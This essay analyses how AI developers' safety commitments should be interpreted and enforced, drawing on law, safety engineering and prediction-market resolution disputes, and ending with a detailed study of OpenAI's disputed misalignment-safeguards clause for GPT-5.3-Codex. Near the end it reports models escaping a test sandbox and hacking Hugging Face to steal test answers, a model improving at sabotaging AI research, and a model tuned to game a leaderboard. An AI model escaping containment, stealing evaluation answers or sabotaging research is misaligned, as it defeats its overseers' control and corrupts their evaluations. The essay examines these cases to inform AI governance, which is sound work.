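Poor proof of safety raises the risk that a careful person should assume, so it matters even though a company might reply that only protection counts and weak paperwork never hurt anyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its tests are sound and the risk is 1 in 50,000, and a 20 per cent chance that the tests missed something and the risk is 1 in 500. The most likely risk is a fifth of the limit, but the average is about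 1 in 2,400, which is about four times the limit. Better tests could bring the average down without any change to the model.

Jurkovic and colleagues also said they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Weak safeguards can be adequate for a weak model, so this doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise. But the favorable verdict may not hold for the next, more capable model, whereas one based on strong safeguards might have lasted longer.

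Whether a framework promises protection or proof depends on its wording. OpenAI's undertaking not to deploy a model whose risk exceeds acceptable levels is literally about the risk itself. But nobody can observe the risk directly, and engineers in other dangerous industries expect the operator to demonstrate safety before starting, so the better reading also requires some proof, though probably not enough to rule out misalignment. Anthropic claimed that the risk was low, and failing the reviewers' stricter test does not by itself breach anything Anthropic promised. The amount of proof anyone can offer at present is also limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

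### When the industry writes the standard

The main objection to the fourth view is that AI companies would be judging their own work. They employ most of the experts and hold most of the data, so they will have a large part in writing any technical standard. If every company tests its models for a few days before release, "industry-consensus best practice" may come to mean a few days of testing. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its makers and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for it. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the hazards that probably destroyed it.

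In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court considered whether following a lax industry custom is a defense to negligence. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather reports that had led others to shelter behind the Delaware breakwater. The tugs' owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand still held them liable. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care but never the measure of it, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts have followed this rule, though Hand may not have needed it to decide the case, since the trial judge had found that most coastal tugs carried radios, often the captains' own.

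A reader can use the industry's standards as evidence of what "adequate" means, but not as conclusive evidence. An AI company that fell below common practice would need a good explanation, and even a company that matched it would have to justify leaving out any cheap and effective precaution.

But Hand had an easier task than a judge in an AI case would have. Radios were cheap and reliable, and he could compare the lost barges with the tows whose captains had heard the forecast. For some AI risks, no comparable precaution may exist yet. In that situation a nuclear regulator must refuse the licence, and a company that has promised to hold a model back until its safeguards are adequate has accepted the same result. For other risks, one company may already have a good precaution that the rest lack, but outsiders can't tell. Cotra writes that researchers at AI companies read their rivals' safety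 reports for practical ideas but generally find too little detail to be much help. Cotra wants companies and evaluators to publish far more of their evidence, so that competitors can copy what works and scientists with no stake in faster progress can help write the standards.

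## The fifth view: fix the test in advance, as forecasting questions do

An engineering committee may take years to agree on a standard, and for many AI risks no committee has finished one. On the fifth view, a company doesn't have to wait for a standard, because it can write down exactly what would count as keeping its promise, and who will decide, before anyone knows how events will turn out.

People who write forecasting questions routinely fix the test in advance. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, volunteers estimate the probability of future events and earn scores for accuracy. On Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets, people buy contracts that normally pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. All three publish resolution criteria, the written conditions for resolving a question as yes or no. The person or body that applies the criteria is called the resolver.

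The best argument for fixing the test in advance is that hardly anyone knows before the event which reading will favour them, so both sides have a reason to want a clear test. Afterwards, each side knows which answer it needs, and even honest people find the favourable reading more natural. A fixed test also gives fair notice, as a published technical standard does. Writing the test can be useful even if no dispute follows, because a company that cannot describe a breach of its promise has probably not decided what it is promising.

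Loose criteria also make forecasts less informative. Let E be the event people care about, a the chance that the resolver says yes if E happens, and b the chance that the resolver says yes if it doesn't. A sensible forecaster should then estimate

P(yes) = a·P(E) + b·(1 − P(E)).

Let a be the chance that a forecasting question resolves "yes" if the event happens, and b the chance that it resolves "yes" if the event doesn't happen. With perfect criteria, a is 1 and b is 0, so the forecast equals the probability of the event. Now suppose the event is 90 per cent likely, but a is only 0.5 and b is 0.1 (invented figures). The forecast is then 46 per cent, and a reader who takes this as the probability of the event will think it about as likely as not. A verdict on a vague safety promise has the same defect, since it may depend as much on who gave it as on what the company did.

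### What a clairvoyant could answer

Question writers check their wording by imagining someone who knows every future fact. The question passes if this clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the writer meant. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit this "clairvoyance test" to Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, though the decision analyst Ronald Howard taught a version of it at Stanford earlier.

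One of the guidelines' examples of a failing question is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant who could watch every model ever built would still have to ask how to tell supplied goals from other goals. Metaculus recommends replacing such a question with several narrower ones. For example, instead of asking whether the United States will decline as a world power, a writer could ask whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

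Some safety commitments pass the test easily. For example, a clairvoyant could say whether Anthropic published a risk report within six months of the previous one. OpenAI's promise about "acceptable levels" of risk fails, and adding a number would not fully fix it. Suppose OpenAI promised to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below 1 in 10,000. The clairvoyant would know whether a disaster happened, but a year without one is likely whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The risk depends on what people could reasonably believe beforehand, which knowing the future doesn't reveal. To pass, the promise would have to refer to something observable, such as the median estimate of a named panel of experts. The clairvoyant could check that estimate, although the panel might be wrong.

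### The parts of a good question

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example of a bad question. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, which would happen months apart. The question writer has to choose one event, such as a member of the public paying for a ride within Greater London in a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat.

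The question then needs a deadline, preferably with a time zone, and a source, with a substitute in case the source disappears. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, points out that the longer a question runs, the more time there is for its assumptions to fail. Naming a source doesn't prevent every dispute. One Polymarket question depends on activity in the bitcoin wallets that Arkham, an analytics firm, attributes to the currency's inventor. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported that traders had challenged two proposed "yes" answers.

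Edge cases are events that might or might not count, such as a free promotional ride or one in which a remote operator takes over at a junction. Question writers can address these in great detail. In one set of terms for contracts about people leaving their jobs, Kalshi distinguishes the day of the announcement, the day the person submits a resignation, the day it takes effect and the day the person leaves.

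The writer should also name the resolver and say when the resolver will annul the question (cancel it without a winner). If Waymo sold its British business before launching, annulment might be fairer than guessing whether the buyer's taxis count. The headline should match the criteria, so that it doesn't mislead people who read nothing else. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, a rule that would exclude almost every promise of "adequate" safeguards.

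### How three platforms settle disputes

Metaculus describes its resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract". Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they keep as close to the written criteria as a reasonable reading allows. If they can't establish what happened, they resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them, they annul it. Either way, nobody gets a score. Someone who first complains about the wording after a question closes needs stronger evidence than someone who complains while it is open, which encourages people to raise problems before they know who will benefit. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide.

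Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, a system in which the holders of a digital token vote. Under Polymarket's rules, anyone can propose an answer by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within two hours, it stands. A challenger must match the bond, and the challenge opens a second round. If somebody challenges the second proposal, both sides submit evidence online for a day or two, and the token holders then vote for about 48 hours. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, they can vote yes, no, "unknown / 50-50" or too early.

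The first stage works only if somebody is watching. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* gives the example of a market on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers that Polymarket resolved wrongly. A weakness of the last stage is that UMA rewards voters who side with the majority and fines the others a little, so voters have a reason to predict each other's votes as well as to read the criteria.

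Kalshi settles its own contracts under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that it applies each contract's terms to information from the source named in the contract. Under its January 2025 rulebook, Kalshi can refer a doubtful case to an Outcome Review Committee, which must make a final decision within 24 hours. If nobody can determine the outcome, Kalshi may pay both sides according to the last traded price, so a contract that last sold for 10 cents pays 10 cents. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* notes that traders have no independent body to appeal to.

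### A suit and a mineral deal

In 2025 Polymarket asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who had dressed in military style since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, would wear a suit. The answer would be yes if, according to a consensus of credible reporting, he was photographed or filmed in one between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he arrived at a NATO dinner in The Hague in a black jacket and matching trousers, without a tie. Several news outlets and one of Polymarket's accounts on X called the outfit a suit. Derek Guy, a menswear writer, thought it was technically a suit but not what most people mean by the word.

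Trading in the market exceeded $200 million. UMA's token holders voted no in July, after repeated challenges and a note from Polymarket that no consensus of credible reporting had confirmed a suit. People who had bet on yes complained that the voters had ignored the reporting they were supposed to follow. They also suspected that large token holders had bet on no, but outsiders could not easily check this because the voters were anonymous.

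The Polymarket question had a deadline and a source but didn't define "suit". "A jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth" would probably have been enough. The source couldn't supply the definition, because a journalist who writes "suit" in a caption isn't deciding how a bet should resolve, and Polymarket hadn't said how many outlets make a consensus. A company that promises to follow "industry-consensus best practices", the phrase in California's SB 53, leaves a similar gap.

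The wording mattered less in a smaller dispute that March. Traders had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the Trump administration before April. The token holders voted yes on 25 March, although the two governments had not reached a deal and did not sign one until 30 April. According to news reports, one holder cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts, and critics accused that holder of voting to win bets. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification but refused refunds because, it said, the market had not failed.

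Careful wording offers little protection if the resolver gains from the wrong answer. Polymarket still uses UMA, and in June 2026 $345 million of trading depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

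The two Ukrainian cases also show that a late clarification does little for a resolver's credibility. The token holders agreed with Polymarket's note about the suit and overrode its clarification about the minerals, and in both cases the losers felt cheated. By the time Polymarket wrote about the suit, everyone could see which side the note would help. Under Polymarket's rules, a clarification cannot change the "fundamental intent" of a question, but someone still has to decide what the intent was. Metaculus is more cautious. It mostly clarifies recently opened questions or adds detail that won't change the meaning much, and it often prefers to cancel a question it cannot fix fairly.

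### Khamenei leaves office

On Kalshi, people could bet on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would be out of office before 1 March 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February. Many traders expected the contract to pay $1, but Kalshi relied on a clause about death in the contract and paid the last price before he died. Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, puts the trading volume at about $21.7 million.

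Kalshi had a good reason for the clause. A contract that pays when a leader dies could reward somebody for arranging the death. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, notes that the CFTC has long prohibited markets that might encourage assassination. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, pointed out that the clause had been in the published rules from the start. He said nobody had lost money because Kalshi had refunded all fees and net losses, though some traders disputed this.

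A refund is much less than a winner expects, and on 5 March two traders sued on behalf of everyone in their position (*Risch v Kalshi complaint*, 2026). The defendants include Kalshi Trading, an affiliate that trades on the exchange, so Kalshi's resolver may not be entirely disinterested either. The disputed winnings total $54 million (CP24, *Kalshi sued over ouster of Iran leader prediction market*, 2026). The traders argue that, with an American fleet nearby, everyone understood that an 85-year-old autocrat was most likely to leave office by dying. They call the contract "clear, unambiguous and binary" (Fox Business, *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets after ‘death carveout’*, 2026).

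On the text alone, Kalshi has the better argument, because a specific clause about death outweighs a general phrase about leaving office. But most people who saw only the headline would have assumed that a dead leader is out of office. When White compared similar markets on President Trump in September 2025, White suspected that many bettors don't read the fine print. Kalshi could have avoided much of the trouble by asking whether Khamenei would leave office alive. The FTC similarly warns advertisers that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

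Other exchanges had worded their questions about Khamenei differently, and Breen's comparison shows how much the wording mattered. (Gemini here is the cryptocurrency exchange, not Google's AI model.)

| Exchange | What the contract asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Will he be out of office by the date, with a separate clause for death? | Last price before his death |
| Gemini | Will he remain supreme leader through 31 March? | No |
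| PredictIt | Will he "resign from, be removed from, leave, or otherwise vacate" office by 1 May? | Yes |
| Polymarket | Will he be out as supreme leader by 28 February, by a consensus of credible reporting? | Traders disputed whether the reports amounted to a consensus in time |

On 2 March Kalshi told the CFTC that it was adding the death clause to its general rulebook to clarify what it already did. Kalshi also warns, on the page of a market about Iran's next leader, that it may use the last price before the market "reasonably anticipated" the circumstances that led to a death, if those circumstances materially affected trading. The new text addresses death explicitly, but it contains two vague standards that the old dispute didn't involve.

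### A bet on AI pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet one of his readers $100 that AI image generators would soon be able to follow complicated instructions. They agreed on five prompts, one of which asked for a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat. A model would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a model got every detail right at least once on three of the five prompts.

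Alexander announced after three months that he had won. He had used Google's Imagen, which would not draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Readers objected to the robots and to errors in the pictures, and he withdrew the claim. By the deadline a newer OpenAI model could draw the scenes, and his opponent conceded.

The robots were a defensible substitution, because Alexander wanted to know whether AI could put the right objects in the right relation to each other, and a robot looking at a cat tests that about as well as a man does. But a person who reads a test by its purpose can easily persuade himself that he has met it. Alexander did so with only $100 and some pride at stake, and a company with a finished model ready to release has a much stronger incentive to do the same. Alexander's readers could correct him because he had published the exact test and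 the pictures. Outsiders who suspect that an AI company has graded itself too generously usually don't have the exact test or the results.

### When the honest answer is no answer

Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its algorithmic news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had introduced one before the question opened, but the question's writer didn't know that. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. A "yes" would have rewarded people for noticing the writer's mistake, and waiting for a second feature would have changed the question.

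Some forecasters think resolvers give up too easily. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* suggests that a resolver can declare an unclear event to be, say, 75 per cent yes and pay out accordingly. That might work well for a company that has kept most parts of a detailed promise. It works less well if nobody knows what the promise required, because the resolver would then be choosing a precise number based only on how they felt.

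People arguing about AI companies rarely annul a question as unanswerable. Critics say a company has broken its promise, and the company denies it. If the company never specified what would count as a breach, it would be more accurate to say that nobody can tell, and to blame the company for the wording rather than for breaking its word.

Metaculus also watches for lopsided questions, which could realistically resolve only one way. Many safety commitments have this fault. If the only evidence of a breach would be in the company's confidential records, outsiders can't establish that a breach occurred, and the company will appear to have complied whatever it did. Such a promise needs a source of evidence outside the company even more than it needs a better definition.

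### Where the comparison with forecasting fails

Most forecasters can't affect the events they predict, but an AI company can do a lot to pass its own test. Polymarket has settled questions about which company has the best AI model by checking LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between chatbots' answers. In April 2025 Meta reached second place there with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as LMArena expected, and updated the policy. If a score determines whether a company may launch a product, its staff will work to raise the score, which may not make the model any safer. The test will eventually need replacing, so someone must have the power to replace it.

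Forecasters can also leave out whatever they cannot define. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* worries that demanding Metaculus's level of precision would stop many people from asking questions. On a forecasting site, the result is a few missing questions. If AI companies promised only what they could measure exactly, they might promise a lot about filters and testing schedules and nothing about loss of control, which could be the larger danger. Splitting a vague promise into precise ones helps, but a company could keep every one of them and still release a model it should have held back.

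The biggest difference is that nobody has to answer a forecasting question. A forecaster who finds the criteria unclear can skip the question, and one who has already answered loses little if the resolver annuls it. When a developer's safety promise is unclear, the public still can't opt out of the AI model's risk, and no one can undo a catastrophe, so simply annulling the promise would favour the company that wrote it. The criteria need to cover cases where the test result is unclear, and for a promise about releasing a dangerous model, the sensible default is that the company does not release it. This resembles reading against the drafter, except that the company accepts the result before the dispute, when it can still write a better test.

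## One disputed clause read five ways: OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. Within a week the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had reviewed the Seoul commitments, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California's SB 53, which had been in force for five weeks. OpenAI had published most of the relevant facts itself, so the two sides were mainly arguing about one line in a table, which makes the dispute a good way to compare the five views.

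### The clause, the note and the accusation

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has a table that matches dangerous capabilities with the risks they create and the safeguards they require. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. At that level, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against harm the model does on its own, rather than misuse by a user. The clause covers use by OpenAI's own staff, not the public launch.

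The neighbouring column describes two risks. One is that cheap, automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The other is that, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a human directing it. It lists this ability in a separate table of subjects for further research. As a "potential response" there, it says it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category.

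GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Near the end, the card adds that OpenAI had "recently realized" that its wording about the misalignment safeguards was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require them. OpenAI had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy.

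OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for autonomy and was relying on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It was monitoring how its staff used the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before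 the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

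The clause came up again in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two later models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased system. They reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Even on OpenAI's narrower reading, it would be hard to argue that the clause did not apply.

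Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Johnston thought they had, but saw room for dispute because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels". That phrase applies to only one of the two ways to reach Critical; a model also qualifies if, given a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold.

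### Which document the law covered

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI now designates as its SB 53 framework, cannot settle the February dispute. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, and it does not contain the disputed clause.

The Preparedness Framework was almost certainly the framework that SB 53 had required OpenAI to publish and follow since 1 January. The Midas Project treated it as such, and in the replies that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the wording meant, not whether the law covered the document. This is not proof, and a prosecutor would look for a statement in which OpenAI designated the document as its SB 53 framework. But if OpenAI denied that it was, the company would have to produce another framework that it had published in time, or admit that it had none.

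In her later article, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, which fits OpenAI's designation of a different document in May. So the state had a better legal basis for enforcing the clause in February, when the model's autonomy was in doubt, than in July, when it was much clearer that the models could act alone.

### What a reasonable reader would find

The list of safeguards includes a requirement with one condition, large-scale internal deployment. The line above it, about misuse, has a different condition, external deployment. OpenAI evidently wrote conditions into this list when it wanted them, and it did not make autonomy a condition of the internal deployment requirement.

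OpenAI's best reply comes from the heading, which describes the safeguards as "risk-specific". If the misalignment safeguards address a risk that arises only with long-range autonomy, a model without that autonomy arguably doesn't need them. OpenAI also says elsewhere in the framework that it chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a deployment could cause severe harm.

An appendix supports the critics. In it, OpenAI lists several claims that would satisfy the misalignment standard, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". In the main table, OpenAI refers to this part of the appendix only for models rated High in cybersecurity. If the requirement already exempted models without autonomy, OpenAI would have had little reason to list lack of autonomy as a way to meet it. Courts try to give every clause some effect, so the better reading is that the requirement covers every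 model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model can't act alone.

The two readings are therefore closer than the argument in February suggested. On either one, OpenAI needs no further misalignment safeguards if the model clearly lacks autonomy. When this is uncertain, OpenAI's reading requires the safeguards only once somebody finds autonomy, while the critics' reading requires them unless OpenAI establishes that autonomy is absent. As evidence of absence, the appendix suggests evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously". The appendix is only illustrative, so weaker evidence might be enough, but OpenAI had admitted that it lacked robust evaluations.

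The research table helps the critics less. OpenAI wrote there that a High rating in any tracked category would lead to a misalignment safeguards report, without adding that the model must be autonomous. But some other responses in the table make sense only after OpenAI has found the relevant capability. For example, it would make autonomous replication a tracked category. OpenAI could argue that the safeguards report was also a response to autonomy it had already found.

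If a court still had doubts, it could read the clause against OpenAI, which drafted it, because a careful reader can find two distinct meanings in the text. An unpublished intention would not help OpenAI, since no reader could have known about it.

On this view, the clause applied and OpenAI probably did not meet it. OpenAI might have argued that it met the standard in another way, since its monitoring suggested the model had a low propensity for misalignment and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of covert deception. In public, though, OpenAI argued that the safeguards were not required and did not claim to have them.

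### How much deference OpenAI's reading deserves

If the second view requires only honesty, OpenAI wins. The risk column gives some support to OpenAI's account of what it meant, and nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI invented that account for this dispute.

OpenAI's reading of the clause would not receive deference under the conditions in *Kisor*. Deciding whether a condition in one column also governs the next takes no knowledge of machine learning. The reading was OpenAI's official position, but the company first published it on the day it released the model, ten months after the framework and just when the broader reading had become inconvenient.

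OpenAI has a better claim to deference on whether the model was autonomous, because that is a technical question. Its answer had some independent support. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on scenarios that required it to plan and carry out an attack in several stages, and the model solved none of them. But American government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours.

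OpenAI treated similar doubts in opposite ways. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated the lack of evidence of autonomy as a reason to go ahead without the safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised the first decision and argued that OpenAI should have applied the same caution to the second. OpenAI has since described its cautious approach to capability thresholds as a practice in its Frontier Governance Framework. It may have had a good reason not to extend that practice to autonomy, which it tracked only as a research subject, but a company seeking deference should give the reason.

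### What the safeguards were for

Someone who reads the clause by its purpose can start from the reason OpenAI gave for it, which is that a model that evades monitoring could hide other dangers from the company. OpenAI's narrower reading fits this purpose reasonably well, because a model that can't work alone for long would have trouble escaping and staying hidden. If OpenAI had been able to measure autonomy reliably, requiring the safeguards for a model that clearly lacked it would have achieved little.

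But OpenAI had made autonomy a research subject, partly because it thought the relevant threat models were not yet mature. A safeguard that begins only when a company detects something it has no good test for may begin too late. OpenAI did have tests and thresholds for cybersecurity, so it could use a High rating as the trigger. The principle of effectiveness therefore favours the critics. The restrictive rule for unilateral declarations would favour OpenAI, but it carries less weight for a company than for a state.

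The Hugging Face incident shows that the danger OpenAI described was real, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex posed it, since the models involved came later and at least one was considerably more capable. A fair reader would judge the February decision on what OpenAI knew at the time.

### What a safety engineer would ask for

Engineers would probably accept OpenAI's explanation of how the columns fit together. In an ordinary hazard analysis, they list the ways a system could cause harm and attach a control to each one. A control is unnecessary if its hazard can't arise, but an engineer who leaves it out has to show that the hazard can't arise.

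OpenAI's definitions make this hard to show. A model can be High in cybersecurity by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Long-range autonomy means carrying out enough steps for something like a cyberattack without human direction. These abilities overlap heavily, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out automation of end-to-end operations at the High level. It is hard to see how the company could be unsure about that yet confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The definitions do differ. Long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and a model that can't run whole attacks can still be High if it is good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If OpenAI was relying on those differences, it needed tests that could detect them.

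The proxy tests don't fill this gap. The model scored 77.3 per cent on TerminalBench 2.0, compared with 64 per cent for its predecessor, according to Mowshowitz. That rise does not prove autonomy, but OpenAI had no robust threshold for judging what score would. Apollo Research also found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. OpenAI's defence relied mainly on the model's inability, and Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments of that kind.

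So an engineer could agree with OpenAI about what the clause meant and still conclude that the company owed the safeguards, at least until it had better evidence. The main weakness of this conclusion is that the industry has no agreed test for autonomy, and an engineer can't fairly demand a result nobody knows how to obtain. OpenAI could still have limited how widely its staff used the model while it looked for a test.

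### How a resolver would score the promise

Suppose a forecasting site had asked in April 2025 whether OpenAI would put a model rated High in cybersecurity into large-scale internal use without misalignment safeguards that met its High standard. The rating is easy to check because OpenAI publishes it. "Large-scale" has no definition. However, OpenAI's monitoring covered "all internal Codex usage", which suggests that many employees were using its coding models.

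The main difficulty is the standard itself. OpenAI can meet it by establishing "one or more" of several claims, but the company didn't specify how much evidence any of them requires. Even someone with every test score and all the monitoring logs would still have to ask OpenAI how much evidence was enough.

A careful resolver would not add the autonomy condition based on the February note, because by then OpenAI had a stake in the answer and the note changed which models counted. The resolver would then have to decide whether the safeguards met the standard. OpenAI's admission about its monitoring suggests a breach, but without a pass mark, some resolvers would reasonably annul the question. If OpenAI had agreed in advance not to proceed on an inconclusive test, the same uncertainty would have kept the model out of large-scale internal use.

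| View | Result for the clause | Strongest contrary point | Fact that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable reader | A High rating is enough, and OpenAI probably fell short | The safeguards are "risk-specific", and the stated risk involves autonomy | An earlier public statement of the narrower meaning |
| Deference to the company | OpenAI complied if honesty is enough, but its reading fails *Kisor*'s conditions | OpenAI's experts had the best information about the model | Dated records showing that OpenAI applied the same reading before it was convenient |
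| Purpose | Leans towards requiring the safeguards | A model without autonomy poses little of this risk | A reliable test for autonomy that OpenAI could have used in February |
| Technical standards | OpenAI owed the safeguards until it could rule out autonomy | The industry has no agreed test | Results showing that the model could not carry out an attack alone |
| Forecasting criteria | The autonomy condition does not count, but a resolver might annul the question | OpenAI conceded that its monitoring was inadequate for a safeguards report | A published pass mark for the safeguards |

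Most of these results depend on who had to resolve the uncertainty about the model's autonomy. OpenAI probably broke its commitment if it had to rule out autonomy, but probably didn't if critics had to establish it. The text favours putting the burden on OpenAI, though that doesn't settle whether California should fine the company.

### Does doubt count against the drafter or for the accused?

Under SB 53, OpenAI would be both the drafter and the accused. The drafter canon would settle any remaining doubt against OpenAI, but courts are more inclined to settle doubt in the accused's favour when the state wants to punish somebody.

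The accused's argument rests on fair notice, the principle that nobody may be penalised under a rule if they could not have known what it required. The Supreme Court applied it in *FCC v. Fox* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, had long treated a single passing swear word as too minor to punish. In 2004 it adopted a stricter policy, then applied it to programmes that Fox and ABC had already broadcast before the change. The ABC stations faced fines of about $1.24 million for showing a few seconds of nudity in a police drama. The court set aside the commission's decisions because the broadcasters had no fair notice that this material could break the rules. It explained that the principle lets people know what the law requires and stops officials from enforcing unclear rules arbitrarily.

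*General Electric v. EPA* (1995) is more useful for the OpenAI dispute because the D.C. Circuit separated what a rule meant from whether the government could punish a company for breaking it. General Electric was disposing of old electrical transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. It rinsed them with a solvent, then distilled the dirty solvent to reuse some of it. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that its regulations did not allow the distilling step and fined the company $25,000. The court accepted the agency's interpretation as permissible but threw out the finding of liability and the fine, because a company reading the regulations and the agency's public statements in good faith could not have identified that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty".

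In both cases, the government wrote the rule and the company had to work out what it meant. OpenAI wrote its own clause, knew why it had chosen the words, and could easily have changed them. *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) concerned a village that required shops to get a licence before selling items marketed for use with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court held that courts should tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, partly because a business can often ask what a rule means before acting. That reason applies even more strongly to OpenAI, which could settle questions about its clause internally.

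But writing the text doesn't entirely remove a company's protection. A court can still surprise the company by finding a meaning that no careful reader had noticed, and the employees who apply a framework may not be the people who wrote it. Enforcement could also still be arbitrary. If an attorney general could pick the harshest conceivable meaning of "appropriate" after an accident, having chosen the word would be little help to the accused company.

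A sensible compromise is to deny a company the fair notice defence if a careful author would have seen the reading used against it. That reading must be more than conceivable, but the company can't escape it by showing that another was possible, because then the vaguest framework would give its author the best defence. Under this rule, fair notice protects a company more when its words are vague than when they are ambiguous. Nobody could calculate beforehand what a court would consider an "acceptable" risk, but anyone checking the safeguards clause could have asked whether autonomy was a condition.

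### Whether California should penalise OpenAI

OpenAI's note weakens its fair-notice defence, because the company acknowledged that its words could convey the critics' reading. OpenAI also said it had realised this only recently. If that is true, the defence has some force for internal use before OpenAI noticed the problem, but much less for anything after 5 February, when OpenAI knew about both readings and could have rewritten the clause, limited internal use or brought the safeguards up to the standard. The company promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the Preparedness Framework as work to come.

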